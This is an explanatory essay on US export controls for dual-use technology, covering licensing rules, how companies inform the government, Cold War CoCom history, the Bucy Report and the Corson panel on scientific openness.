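# Export controls on dual-use technology and how companies inform governments of military-relevant capabilities

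## What export controls cover and what companies must tell the government

Export controls are laws that require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical know-how to foreign buyers. Most industrial countries require licenses to sell weapons abroad. Many also require them for commercial products that an army or a weapons laboratory could use, such as precision machine tools, encryption software and, since 2022, the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Officials seldom know these products as well as their makers do, so the system depends heavily on what companies tell the government.

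A dual-use item is a product, piece of software or body of know-how with both civilian and military uses. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of these items under its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *Part 772*, the glossary to those rules, gives nearly the same definition and adds uses in "proliferation", the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of missiles. Because a literal reading would cover even trucks and boots, governments publish control lists, which define by technical parameters the items that need a license for some destinations. The US Commerce Control List has ten categories, from nuclear materials to rocket engines. *Part 774—The Commerce Control List* explains that items that fall under the EAR but have no entry on the list are labeled EAR99. Companies can send these to most buyers without a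 license.

The State Department licenses the export of everything on the US Munitions List, while BIS handles dual-use items and some military ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, a firm that makes anything on the Munitions List must register with the State Department and pay a yearly fee, even if it never exports. It also needs a license for nearly every foreign sale, whatever the buyer intends. For a dual-use item, the need for a license depends on the destination, the user and the use. A firm that cannot tell which department has authority over its product can ask the State Department for a ruling. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a Cold War study by the National Academies, called the arms controls relatively straightforward and the dual-use system more complex. This is plausible,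 since dual-use goods such as lathes have a much wider range of potential buyers than weapons do.

### What counts as an export

BIS treats any shipment or transmission out of the United States as an export, including an email with a design file attached. A reexport is the later movement of the item from one foreign country to another, so a German dealer who sells an American lathe to a factory in Turkey may need a US license. If the lathe stays in Germany but goes to a new user or is put to a new use, BIS calls this an in-country transfer, which can also require a license. The rules also cover some goods that have never been in the United States, if they were made using American technology or a plant that is itself a product of American technology.

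When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, US law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, known as a deemed export. Letting the person see equipment counts as a release if it reveals the technology. *Deemed Exports*, a guide from East Tennessee State University, gives laboratory tours, telephone calls and shared computer files as everyday examples. The rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs.

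Many firms that use cloud storage would otherwise export technology by accident, so BIS has made an exception. Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if end-to-end encryption of a set standard protects the files and the company does not deliberately store them in a country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that it will release the technology, needs the same authorization as for the technology itself.

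### One machine tool, step by step

Suppose a pump factory in Vietnam orders a computer-controlled lathe from an American manufacturer. BIS designates Vietnam as a country controlled for national security reasons.

The builder first classifies the machine. Machine tools of this kind have the code 2B001, in which the 2 stands for materials processing and the B for test, inspection and production equipment. In Britain's wording, one line of the entry covers a lathe only if it can coordinate two or more axes at once to cut a contour. The lathe must also be able to return to a set position, coming from the same direction each time, to within 0.9 micrometers along an axis with less than a meter of travel. (A human hair is very roughly 70 micrometers thick.) That line excludes special-purpose machines that can make only crankshafts, or only dental prostheses, however accurate they are.

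Manufacturers supply the figure that determines whether a machine needs an export license. Under the technical notes to the EU control list, a manufacturer may measure five machines of a model and state one value for the whole model instead of testing each machine. Manufacturers whose value lies just outside the limit should reaffirm it every eighteen months. The procedure is careful, but manufacturers carry it out on their own machines, and a difference of a tenth of a micrometer can decide whether a sale needs a license.

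A company unsure where its product falls on the list can file a classification request to get an official ruling. BIS will also advise whether it is likely to license a particular sale, but under *15 C.F.R. Part 748—Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, this advice does not bind it to issue the license later.

In the license application, the exporter then has to state who will use the lathe and for what. BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, so the exporter cannot name a freight forwarder. For many sales, the buyer signs a Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser, or the buyer's government issues an end-user certificate. Under an older text of the rule, the exporter had to file the first application within six months of the document's signature. The exporter passes on this promise from the buyer or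 its government, along with whatever the exporter itself knows about the factory.

BIS has nine days to grant the license, deny it, return it, ask for more information or refer it to the departments of State, Defense and Energy as appropriate. A department that receives the file has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Disagreements go to an Operating Committee chaired by Commerce, and from there to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant-secretary-level officials decide by majority vote. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA's nonproliferation center have seats on both committees but no vote. Their presence still matters, because the CIA's information about the pump factory may be the only evidence that did not come from the seller or the buyer. The whole process, including disputes, should take no more than 90 days.

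Approval often comes with conditions. For a machine tool, BIS might specify the building where it must be kept, forbid resale, or require the factory to admit inspectors. Enforcement officers and embassy staff can visit before the licensing decision (a pre-license check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification). The Congressional Research Service counted export control officers in seven foreign countries in 2020, and BIS commits to respecting the host country's law as far as possible, so in practice a visit needs some local cooperation. An inspector can confirm that the machine is where the license requires it to be, but it is much harder to establish what the factory has made with it.

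### Knowledge, catch-all rules and is-informed letters

A lathe that does not meet the 0.9-micrometer threshold for control may still need an export license. Under a catch-all rule, an exporter must apply for a license for an otherwise uncontrolled item if it knows the item is for a forbidden end use or end user. BIS has such rules for work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and for certain supercomputers and chip factories.

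The rule on military customers, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, covers every item under the EAR for Russia and Belarus, but only the items on a separate list for China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Military end users include the national police and any company whose work is meant to support the production, repair or operation of military items. BIS publishes the names of some of these companies but warns that the names are not exhaustive, so exporters must identify any other military end users in the countries covered by the rule themselves.

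In US export law, knowledge includes both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS infers that awareness when someone consciously disregards facts or willfully avoids learning them, so a sales manager can't avoid having knowledge by telling staff not to ask about a customer. Warning signs, called red flags, include a buyer turning down routine installation and training or ordering a machine far too precise for its line of business. An exporter who encounters a red flag must find a satisfactory explanation for it, or else drop the sale or apply for a license.

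The definition of "knowledge" does not say how high a "high probability" must be. In *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), BIS proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and asking what a reasonable person would have concluded, but the definition in force in August 2026 still has the old wording. The rules also do not settle when a firm, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something, as the specialist Export Law Blog has pointed out. These questions now have practical consequences for exporters. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) describes a $140 million resolution over exports of chip-design software to China in which BIS relied on the high-probability part of the definition. Carlson regards it as an escalation.

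BIS can also settle the question of what a company knew by sending it an is-informed letter, which tells the company that a specific export now needs a license. BIS does not have to publish a general rule first. It can even give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. Goods already in transit must go no further without a license, and a company that ships anyway faces the same penalties as for any other unlicensed export. The letter binds only its recipient, so a competitor with a similar product may go on selling until it learns of the problem itself or gets its own letter.

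BIS (2024) describes some milder notices. A supplier-list letter names foreign firms that have passed sensitive goods to countries such as Russia. A red-flag letter warns a company that a particular customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item that the company previously sold to that customer. Neither letter creates a license requirement, but if a company receives a red-flag letter and ships without resolving the warning, BIS will count that against the company when setting a penalty.

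### How companies inform the government

Officials use these letters to inform companies. Most information goes from companies to officials, through channels that differ in who initiates them and how severely lying can be punished.

False statements in export filings carry the ordinary export penalties. The Congressional Research Service puts the criminal maximum at $1 million and 20 years in prison per violation. The civil maximum is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar the offender from exporting. Outside export filings, a general federal law makes knowingly false statements to the government punishable by up to five years in prison.

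| Channel | Who starts it | What the company discloses | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| License application | The company, when a rule requires it | The item, the parties, the end use | Export penalties |
| Classification request | The company, usually by choice | Technical specifications | Export penalties; the ruling is worthless for a product that differs from the description |
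| Advance notice | The company, before certain license-free shipments | The item, the buyer and the planned shipment | Export penalties |
| Technical advisory committee | Commerce, which appoints members from industry | What products can do and what foreign rivals sell | Up to five years for a knowing lie; nothing for a self-serving opinion |
| Compulsory industrial survey | BIS | Sales, capacity, suppliers, research | Up to five years; refusal to answer can bring a $10,000 fine or a year in prison |
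| Voluntary self-disclosure | The company, after it finds a possible violation | What it shipped, to whom, and how it happened | Export penalties, and loss of the discount for coming forward |
| Informal contact | Either side | Whatever the company chooses | Up to five years for a knowing lie; silence is usually free |

A company's statements in a license application remain in effect after it applies, and it must tell BIS if a material fact changes, for instance if it hears that the pump factory has a new owner. An advance notice is less demanding. The company tells officials about a shipment and may go ahead unless they object within a fixed time.

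The advisory committees and surveys help the government write the rules more than apply them. Engineers from industry sit with officials on the committees and advise on where to set parameters. BIS can compel answers to its surveys under the Defense Production Act of 1950, and it needs this information for its studies of individual technologies. In a study of milling and grinding machine tools, for example, BIS set out to examine the effect of US controls, the practice of other governments, the economic state of the sector and foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer can get a comparable machine from a country that does not control it. Manufacturers know most of this better than anyone, but they also have a direct interest in the outcome.

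Self-disclosure is voluntary, but it affects the penalty. When a company reports its own violation, BIS usually starts from about half the penalty it would otherwise use. Since 2024, BIS's penalty guidelines have also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as grounds for a higher penalty.

Informal contact is the hardest channel to study because it leaves few public records, and it can be very difficult to establish afterward who told whom. One example is Project Guardian, in which BIS asks a company to watch for a certain buyer or for inquiries about a certain product, suspend any matching order and call the local enforcement office. Cooperation earns the company credit in a later penalty case, even an unrelated one. Intelligence services have also long interviewed business people who return from foreign plants.

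### The price of telling

The builder of the lathe knows what the machine can do, including things the brochure omits. Officials may know, from intelligence they cannot share, that the pump factory's sister company makes torpedoes. Neither side can judge the sale well without the other, but the company risks losing the order if it discloses what it knows. If the buyer were Chinese and the lathe fell under the military end-use rule, the builder would have to tell BIS everything it knew about the military use in its application, which BIS would review with a presumption of denial. If the builder had noticed nothing and no other rule applied, it could have shipped without applying. The broad definition of knowledge, the penalties and the reduced penalties for self-disclosure are all meant to make staying silent worse for the company than losing the order, but they work only if someone is likely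 to find out.

Refusing a license can also be a mistake. *The Export Administration Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2010) describes a long-running dispute between those who put security concerns first and those who think that controls make American firms lose markets and jobs and ultimately weaken national security too. Much of the dispute is about foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get comparable goods from other countries, and officials again have to ask the company about this. A builder that reports that a Swiss or Japanese rival sells an equally good lathe may well be right, but it has a strong incentive to say so even if it is wrong. To check, officials need someone else who knows the machines as well, and most such people work for the builder's competitors or customers.

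## 1949 to 1978: embargo lists and the Bucy Report's case for controlling know-how

American peacetime export controls began as a response to shortages. After the Second World War, Europe needed food, chemicals and raw materials to rebuild, and the US government kept its wartime restrictions so that foreign demand would not drain supplies at home. Late in 1948 it also began requiring licenses for exports to the Soviet bloc. The Export Control Act of 1949 authorized both policies in peacetime and added a third purpose, support for foreign policy. Congress considered the Act temporary but kept extending it for twenty years.

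The Act let the President control "any articles, materials, or supplies, including technical data", so the law covered know-how from the start. Under it, the government restricted virtually all trade with communist countries, according to *National Security and Foreign Policy Export Controls* (1990), a paper by the consultancy International Business-Government Counsellors for the National Academy of Sciences. Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (1991) identifies two features of the Act that survived its many revisions: the executive branch had wide discretion over what to control, and its rule-making was largely exempt from public comment and almost immune from court review. A company that thought a control was mistaken therefore had little choice but to take its case to the officials who had imposed it.

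### CoCom

American controls would achieve little if the Soviet Union could buy the same goods in Britain or West Germany. President Truman sent Averell Harriman, his Secretary of Commerce, to Europe to enlist the allies, and in 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in Paris. Marks's 2023 commentary *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* describes CoCom as a gentlemen's understanding with no treaty behind it. The Battle Act of 1951 gave the United States some leverage by threatening to cut off economic aid to any country that would not help keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union. The allies also had a military reason to cooperate. In the early 1950s NATO decided to rely on better weapons instead of matching the Soviet bloc in troops and tanks, a strategy that could work only while the bloc lacked the technology.

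CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and an Industrial List for other dual-use items. It had no method of its own for deciding what belonged on them, according to the National Academies' *The U.S. and Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (1991). Member governments proposed additions and removals, which took effect if no member objected. Under guidance the members agreed on in 1978, strategic items included equipment designed for military use, unique technology that would significantly help an adversary's forces, and anything the communist countries lacked so badly that they could not close the gap in a reasonable time during a war.

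Exceptions also required unanimous approval. A firm that wanted to sell a listed item to Poland, for example, applied to its own government. That government could then submit the case to CoCom in Paris, where any other member could block it. For less sensitive items, CoCom promised favorable consideration or left the decision to the national government. The United States used its veto most often, and it also controlled many items that CoCom did not.

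Members still had to judge each sale from whatever the seller's government passed on. *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a set of case studies by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes an allied country's request in the early 1970s to sell Poland the technology and equipment to mass-produce integrated circuits. The firm involved did not make such equipment itself, so officials in Washington suspected that the package included American machines. The firm's documents gave the type and quantity of the machines but no brand or model, and the country's delegate had refused to supply such details in earlier cases. The report to President Nixon mentioned the suspicion only in passing, and in March 1972 he dropped the American objection, against the advice of Commerce and Defense. Soon afterward an official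 of an American semiconductor firm told the government that a team from his company had toured Polish plants and seen equipment that looked identical to American machines except for the label. A US team went to look some months later, but the Poles did not let it see the equipment.

For several years China faced a stricter embargo than the Soviet Union. After China entered the Korean War, the United States led its allies in setting up a parallel committee, CHINCOM, to enforce additional restrictions known as the China Differential. CHINCOM merged into CoCom in 1957, but Marks notes that the United States kept its own tougher rules for China until the Nixon administration relaxed them.

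By 1969, American exporters wanted a share of trade with the East, and Nixon wanted to use trade to influence Soviet behavior. That year Congress replaced the 1949 law with the Export Administration Act, which was meant to balance security against exports. Congress also recommended for the first time that officials consider whether a product was available from foreign suppliers when deciding on a license.

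### The Bryant grinders

Bryant Chuck Grinder, a machine-tool company in Vermont, made machines for grinding the rings of very small ball bearings. These precision bearings have many civilian uses, but they also go into the gyroscopes that guide missiles. The Commerce Department revoked licenses to sell such machines to the Soviet Union in 1961, then approved such licenses in 1972. A GAO case study does not name the company, but the date, machines and earlier refusal it describes match the Bryant sale.

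Four months before the approval, the interagency committee that reviewed such cases had unanimously recommended denial, even though it had evidence that several foreign manufacturers sold comparable machines. The recommendation reached the White House just before Nixon's visit to Moscow, but nobody adopted it. Some time after his return, officials reopened the case, arguing that the Soviets could buy the machines elsewhere. This contradicted Nixon's stated policy, which excluded that argument when an export would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware.

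The Commerce Department then sent one of its technicians to a Swiss bearing manufacturer that had reportedly sold bearings and grinders to the Soviet Union. He watched American and Swiss grinders running side by side, talked at length with a senior plant official and concluded without reservation that the machines were comparable. The American company and officials of the machine tool association had reached similar conclusions. The Defense Department withdrew its objection without addressing whether anyone could persuade the Swiss not to sell.

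GAO does not report that the company claimed the bearings would be only for civilian use. It found that every official who reviewed the case knew the machines could, and probably would, ease Soviet military shortages of precision bearings. As far as the record shows, nobody misled the government about the end use. The decision depended on foreign availability, and Commerce sent someone to check. But for some milling machines that Commerce licensed the same year for the Kama River truck plant, officials relied on the applicant's information about European competitors and on their own technical review, without visiting a foreign plant or talking to other manufacturers.

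Critics later blamed the Bryant sale for the accuracy of Soviet missiles. An article in *Parade* magazine, carried by The San Bernardino County Sun on September 6, 1981, put the sale at 164 machines for $20 million. According to the article, the best Soviet intercontinental missile in 1972 often missed its target by three miles or more. The article reported that the SS-18 could now hit within 500 feet of its target and destroy American missiles in their silos, with the help of Bryant's machines and American computers and know-how.

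Both distances are badly wrong. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) draws on Soviet archives that give each missile's accuracy as the distance from the target within which half of its warheads should land. A missile that entered service in 1971, before the Bryant sale, was already accurate to 0.96 kilometers (about 0.6 miles). The first SS-18, in development from 1969, was accurate to about 0.7 kilometers. An improved version, begun in 1976 and deployed from 1979, was accurate to 0.37 kilometers (roughly 1,200 feet). American intelligence also overestimated the improved missiles' accuracy, at 220 to 280 meters, but by much less than the magazine, which put it at 500 feet (about 150 meters).

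The SS-18 became nearly twice as accurate in the years after the sale, and Russian sources attribute much of the improvement to better guidance, so better bearings may have helped. But the accuracy figures can't show whose machines made the bearings, or how much the bearings contributed. Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency, says only that the grinders may have filled a gap in Soviet guidance production. If the Swiss machines were as good, an American refusal would have made little difference unless the Swiss also refused. There is much stronger evidence for the narrower charge that officials approved the machines while expecting them to relieve a military shortage.

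### The Bucy Report

In the mid-1970s the Pentagon asked its outside advisers, the Defense Science Board, to examine the export of American technology. Their report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), became known as the Bucy Report, after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who chaired the task force. Its main argument was that the government was controlling the wrong thing. "Technology is not science and it is not products," Bucy wrote (quoted in Grotegut, *International Technology Transfer, The Rope To Hang The West*, 1989). By technology he meant the specific know-how a company needs to define, design and manufacture a product.

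Six of the fifteen people on the task force, counting its secretary, worked for companies: two for Texas Instruments and one each for McDonnell Douglas, General Electric, Perkin-Elmer and Xerox. The rest came from government, including the CIA, the Commerce Department and the White House. Industry had more weight in the subcommittees, which examined airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices (mainly semiconductors). A company executive chaired each one. On the first three, one Defense Department official sat with four to six executives from firms such as Boeing, Lockheed, Pratt & Whitney and Hewlett-Packard. The semiconductor group included Gordon Moore of Intel.

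All four subcommittees concluded that detailed knowledge of how to design and make things matters far more to a country's military strength than research results or finished products. A country that buys a jet engine can fly one aircraft with it. If it learns to design and build engines, it can make as many as it needs and improve them, and the seller can't take the knowledge back. The task force also thought that a buyer could rarely discover current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart.

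It recommended that controls concentrate on the following:

- Design and manufacturing information with detailed instructions, especially when the seller also teaches the buyer how to use it.
- "Keystone" equipment, meaning a machine for manufacturing, inspection or testing that completes a production line. If the rest of the line is general-purpose equipment, the buyer may need only this one machine to start production.
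- Products that come with sophisticated information on operation, application or maintenance, as large computers and jet engines often did.

A precision bearing grinder seems to qualify as keystone equipment, so the task force's approach would probably have counted against the Bryant sale.

The task force also ranked 17 ways of transferring technology, from active ones, in which the seller sets out to teach the buyer, to passive ones, in which the seller supplies only what is already widely available.

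| Effectiveness | Methods, in the task force's order |
|---|---|
| High | Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run; licenses with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with ongoing contact; training in high-technology areas |
| Intermediate | Processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licenses with know-how; documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits |
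| Low | Licenses without know-how; products without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

The Defense Science Board admitted that its ranking of transfer methods was arbitrary, but the four subcommittees had agreed closely on it. The Board wanted tight control of the methods at the top and decontrol of those at the bottom. Officials would still control finished products of direct military significance, but would judge them by what they enabled the user to do, regardless of the use the buyer declared. The ranking measures how effectively each method transfers know-how, which is not quite the same as military danger. Processing equipment sold without know-how is well down the list, yet a keystone machine is dangerous even if the seller teaches the buyer nothing.

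The task force wanted controls to preserve American lead time, the number of years by which the United States was ahead. It did not expect them to stop the spread of technology for good. It said officials should weigh what a buyer would gain at once against what it would soon learn anyway when the United States and the buyer's country were both making small improvements to the same technique. When the United States had made a breakthrough, the task force wanted officials to deny communist countries every key part of it, and to share it with CoCom members only if they protected it.

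The report especially criticized end-use statements and the "safeguards" that the government attached to some computer sales. For a small or medium-sized computer, the safeguards could be as little as an occasional visit by the seller's representative. For a large one, the seller might have to keep staff on site and submit a detailed monthly account of how the buyer used the machine. In each case the seller had to report its own customer's violations, and the task force thought this conflict of interest made rigorous enforcement unlikely. Employees who policed a customer abroad also had no diplomatic protection if local authorities turned on them. Reporting a moderate violation could even lose the seller business, because the usual response was to ban further sales of supporting products for that use.

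### Policing know-how

The Kama River foundry project provides good evidence for the report's main claim. During the work, the Soviet Union kept a large rotating group of its best engineers at the Pullman Corporation in the United States. Gustafson thinks they learned how to organize design, assembly, costing and quality control, which they could hardly have learned from documents. However, he argues that the receiver's ability matters as much as the method of transfer. Large imports of chemical plants and machine tools did not enable the Soviets to make their own advances in these fields. They learned quickly from foreign technology in heavy electrical equipment and welding, where they were already strong. On this view, the most effective barriers to technology transfer were often within the Soviet economy itself. Gustafson did not propose basing licensing decisions on an industry's ability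 to learn, though, because nobody in the West knew enough about individual Soviet industries.

Know-how is also much harder to define than a product. An official can check a lathe against a limit in micrometers, but has no comparable measure for "corporate memory", the airframe and instrument subcommittees' term for the collective experience of a company's staff. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that American consultants and technical institutes might pass on controlled technology without realizing that the law applied to them, and that the government might never learn of it. Some CoCom countries had no legal power to control technical data.

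In 1978, an American company got licenses to send the Soviet Union technical data on advanced metal coatings. The Defense Department had first opposed them because it saw no appreciable difference between this technology and the methods used for military jet engines. It agreed to the most sensitive license after company representatives told it that application methods were available from many foreign sources, but on the condition that the company share only technology available in June 1978 and not demonstrate how to apply the coating beyond standard forms. GAO called the compromise unenforceable and poorly conceived. The licenses did not name a final recipient, although the company had eventually told officials that the data was for the ministry of shipbuilding. When the government suspended the licenses in January 1980, the company reported that it had already transferred all the data,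 which supports the task force's warning that the release of know-how is irreversible.

Exporting products could be dangerous as well. In 1970 Commerce licensed seismic systems for Soviet oil exploration. The systems contained array processors, fast computing devices that could also help detect submarines. The Naval Research Laboratory had recognized this use almost immediately after the processor was developed in 1967, and it was public knowledge by mid-1968. Yet the licensing officials compared the system's speed and capacity with the existing limits and never considered the processor's military use. In GAO's opinion, the officials would have stopped the sale if the rules had required Defense to consult its own researchers.

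The Pentagon needed expert advice, but the experts in the Bucy subcommittees mostly worked for companies that the controls would affect. They recommended quick approval for most commercial product sales, which would have suited their employers. Stricter rules on know-how could also suit an established company. In three of the four industries, the subcommittees found that some firms had sold know-how that their competitors considered proprietary, so a ban would have protected those competitors. But the same executives also asked for tight control of joint ventures and turnkey plants, which many large companies might have wanted to sell. These interests don't make the advice wrong, but it would have been hard to check, since the task force itself thought that Defense had too few technical staff assigned to export controls.

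### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

In March 1979, GAO's *Export Controls* described the American process for deciding what to control as unwieldy and time-consuming, and reported that CoCom allies found the US position inflexible. Later that year, Congress endorsed the Bucy recommendations in the Export Administration Act, which called for the Defense Department to draw up a Militarily Critical Technologies List as a guide to the most important know-how.

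The Bucy Report had promised a shorter and simpler system, but the first version of the list, which Defense published in October 1980, was enormous. It included videodisk recording, polymeric materials and dozens of other equally broad entries. Gustafson wrote that if it had automatically become the official control list, as some had urged, the entire Commerce Department would not have been large enough to run the program.

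He attributes the problem to how the list was built. The compilers named technologies that could do harm if a military competitor had them, without asking how they would be transferred or whether the Soviets could use them. Modern weapons depended on so many civilian techniques, from new alloys to data processing, that almost any advanced technology qualified. The Bucy task force had offered ways to narrow the choice, including the method of transfer and the size of the American lead, but these vary by sale and over time, so they are hard to write into a general list. Defense probably also had little incentive to leave things out, since Commerce would handle most of the extra license applications, while Defense would take the blame if an omitted technology turned up in a Soviet weapon.

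The list therefore remained advisory. The Reagan administration's proposals included expanding the list of critical technologies, tightening export controls and doing more to counter industrial espionage (Congressional Research Service, 1982). A National Academies panel under Lew Allen later criticized the list's use as a basis for controls.

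## 1979 to 1991: the Corson and Allen reports on research, foreign supply and cost

In the early 1970s, American intelligence agencies had no instructions to look for Soviet collection of Western technology, and few sources who could report it. A few officials suspected an organized campaign but had only anecdotes. Weiss recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that a Soviet visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Leading figures of the Soviet computer industry got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add visits to nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm, which left the Defense Department no time to object.

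Much better evidence arrived in 1981 from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated the technology his colleagues collected. Under the code name Farewell, he gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents, which France shared with the United States. The documents named more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB's technology collectors, and showed what it still wanted. Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. According to Weiss, the CIA also slipped flawed chips and turbines into Soviet supply channels with help from American companies. He calls this operation a great success, but he is not an independent judge because he proposed it.

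### What the Soviet Union was collecting

The CIA published an assessment of the Soviet effort in April 1982. The next month, its deputy director, Admiral Bobby Inman, told a Senate subcommittee that Soviet and East European intelligence services had made about 70 percent of the militarily useful acquisitions. He said most of the rest came from legal purchases and open publications, and only a small percentage from direct exchanges between scientists and students (Inman, 1982, *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*).

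The Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gave far more detail, apparently from Soviet records. Designers in the defense industries sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission. The Commission set aside about half a billion rubles a year and assigned the requests to the intelligence services and other collectors. The Soviets obtained 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents a year, and around 90 percent of the documents were unclassified.

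Many of these acquisitions were products, which the Bucy Report had wanted to control less tightly than know-how. Most of the Commission's technology requests seem to have been for hardware only. Soviet engineers copied an Intel microprocessor so closely that they kept part of its model number. The Defense Department concluded that protecting dual-use products was just as important as protecting design know-how. It also expected copying to become harder as chips grew more complex, so the Bucy task force may mainly have been too early in doubting how much could be learned from finished products.

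A second Soviet program bought production equipment in bulk, often through private traders who used false end users and dummy firms. One of them, the West German Richard Mueller, at one time had more than 75 companies. In 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven advanced American computers through firms in South Africa and West Germany, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment. The Defense Department thought manufacturers had rarely taken part in such diversions knowingly and had often been victims. A deceived exporter could give the government only the buyer's false story.

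It was much harder to measure how far all this helped the Soviet military. Soviet ministries recorded the time and money each acquisition saved. By their account, documents on the American F-18 fighter saved about five years of work on a new radar, and research that would have cost $55 million in the United States. Soviet managers had reason to exaggerate the savings, though the Defense Department thought the totals were conservative. More importantly, these figures measure research effort, which is only loosely related to military strength. The same paper says that the Soviet Union still took about as long to field advanced weapons, although the weapons were better and the savings freed resources for other projects. A secret CIA paper described the harm to Western security as "difficult-to-measure, but identifiable", which seems a fair summary of the evidence.

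### The Corson panel

Meanwhile, officials had begun applying export controls to scientific meetings. In February 1980 they told the organizers of a conference on bubble memory, a form of computer storage, that admitting scientists from communist countries required an export license. In August 1982 the Defense Department blocked presentations at an optical engineering symposium in San Diego with less than ten days' notice. More than 150 of the 626 papers were withdrawn, according to *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (Wallerstein, 1982).

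The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academies study of the problem, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. His panel held three two-day meetings with officials from several departments and intelligence agencies. Six members with top-level clearances also met intelligence officials twice to examine secret evidence.

The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of militarily useful American technology, but very little of it through universities. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reports that officials could not show the panel a documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a loss critical to national security. Some Soviet visitors had strayed from their agreed field of study or broken travel restrictions, but the panel members with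 security clearances found no significant consequences.

The intelligence agencies had not looked very hard for losses of this kind because they gave priority to espionage and illegal trade. Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982), in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, admitted that finding such losses was a "needle in the haystack" problem and that tracing any lost technology to a particular weapon would be very difficult. They also found that intelligence officers and scientists understood each other poorly. Some intelligence officers thought it suspicious when a Soviet visitor spent a long time in the library, although most American researchers did the same. Some American scientists filed reports on foreign visitors late or not at all, even when a government contract required them.

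The Defense Department's later figures mostly support the panel. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and two state committees, which collected mainly through open and academic contacts, met about 20 percent of the Commission's fully satisfied requests but supplied only about 5 percent of the acquisitions the Soviets judged most significant. However, the number of American universities on Soviet target lists had grown from about 20 to more than 60, and the Soviets counted some material from scientific conferences among their most valuable acquisitions. From universities, the Soviets mainly sought applied technology and engineering and showed little interest in basic research.

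This fits the panel's own distinction, close to the Bucy Report's, between research results and production know-how, which a visitor learns through long work alongside a research team. The panel therefore recommended no limits at all on university research unless it involved a technology that met all four of these tests:

- It is developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
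- It has identifiable direct military uses, or is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Research on monoclonal antibodies fails the third test because the panel saw no significant military advance that could come from it. Aerodynamics has obvious military importance but was developing too slowly to qualify. Parts of microelectronics might pass all four tests.

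For work that passed but did not justify classification, the panel would have let the government write limits into research contracts. A contract could exclude citizens of certain countries from the project, or require the researcher to send a manuscript to the funding agency when submitting it for publication. The agency could ask for changes within 60 days but could not order them. The panel wanted the government to use such contracts rather than export rules for these gray areas in the university research it funded. It also called for drastic cuts to the Militarily Critical Technologies List, by then about 700 pages long.

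The panel based these proposals on a general argument it called "security by accomplishment". It argued that scientists work faster when they can see and criticize each other's results, and that American industry was better than Soviet industry at turning new ideas into products. Some findings would inevitably help the Soviet Union, but the panel expected openness to keep the United States ahead. Nobody had measured this effect either, and the panel supported its argument mainly with historical examples such as the transistor, which spread quickly after the free release of information about it in the early 1950s.

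### The fundamental research exclusion

President Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excluded proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. It made classification the means of controlling federally funded work at universities and laboratories, and required agencies to decide whether to classify the work before awarding a grant or contract. As written, the directive allowed fewer restrictions than the Corson panel, which would have permitted contract limits on some unclassified work.

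But the directive's last sentence allowed restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that a memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive stressed this power. The directive's effect therefore depended largely on how the Commerce Department wrote its own rules.

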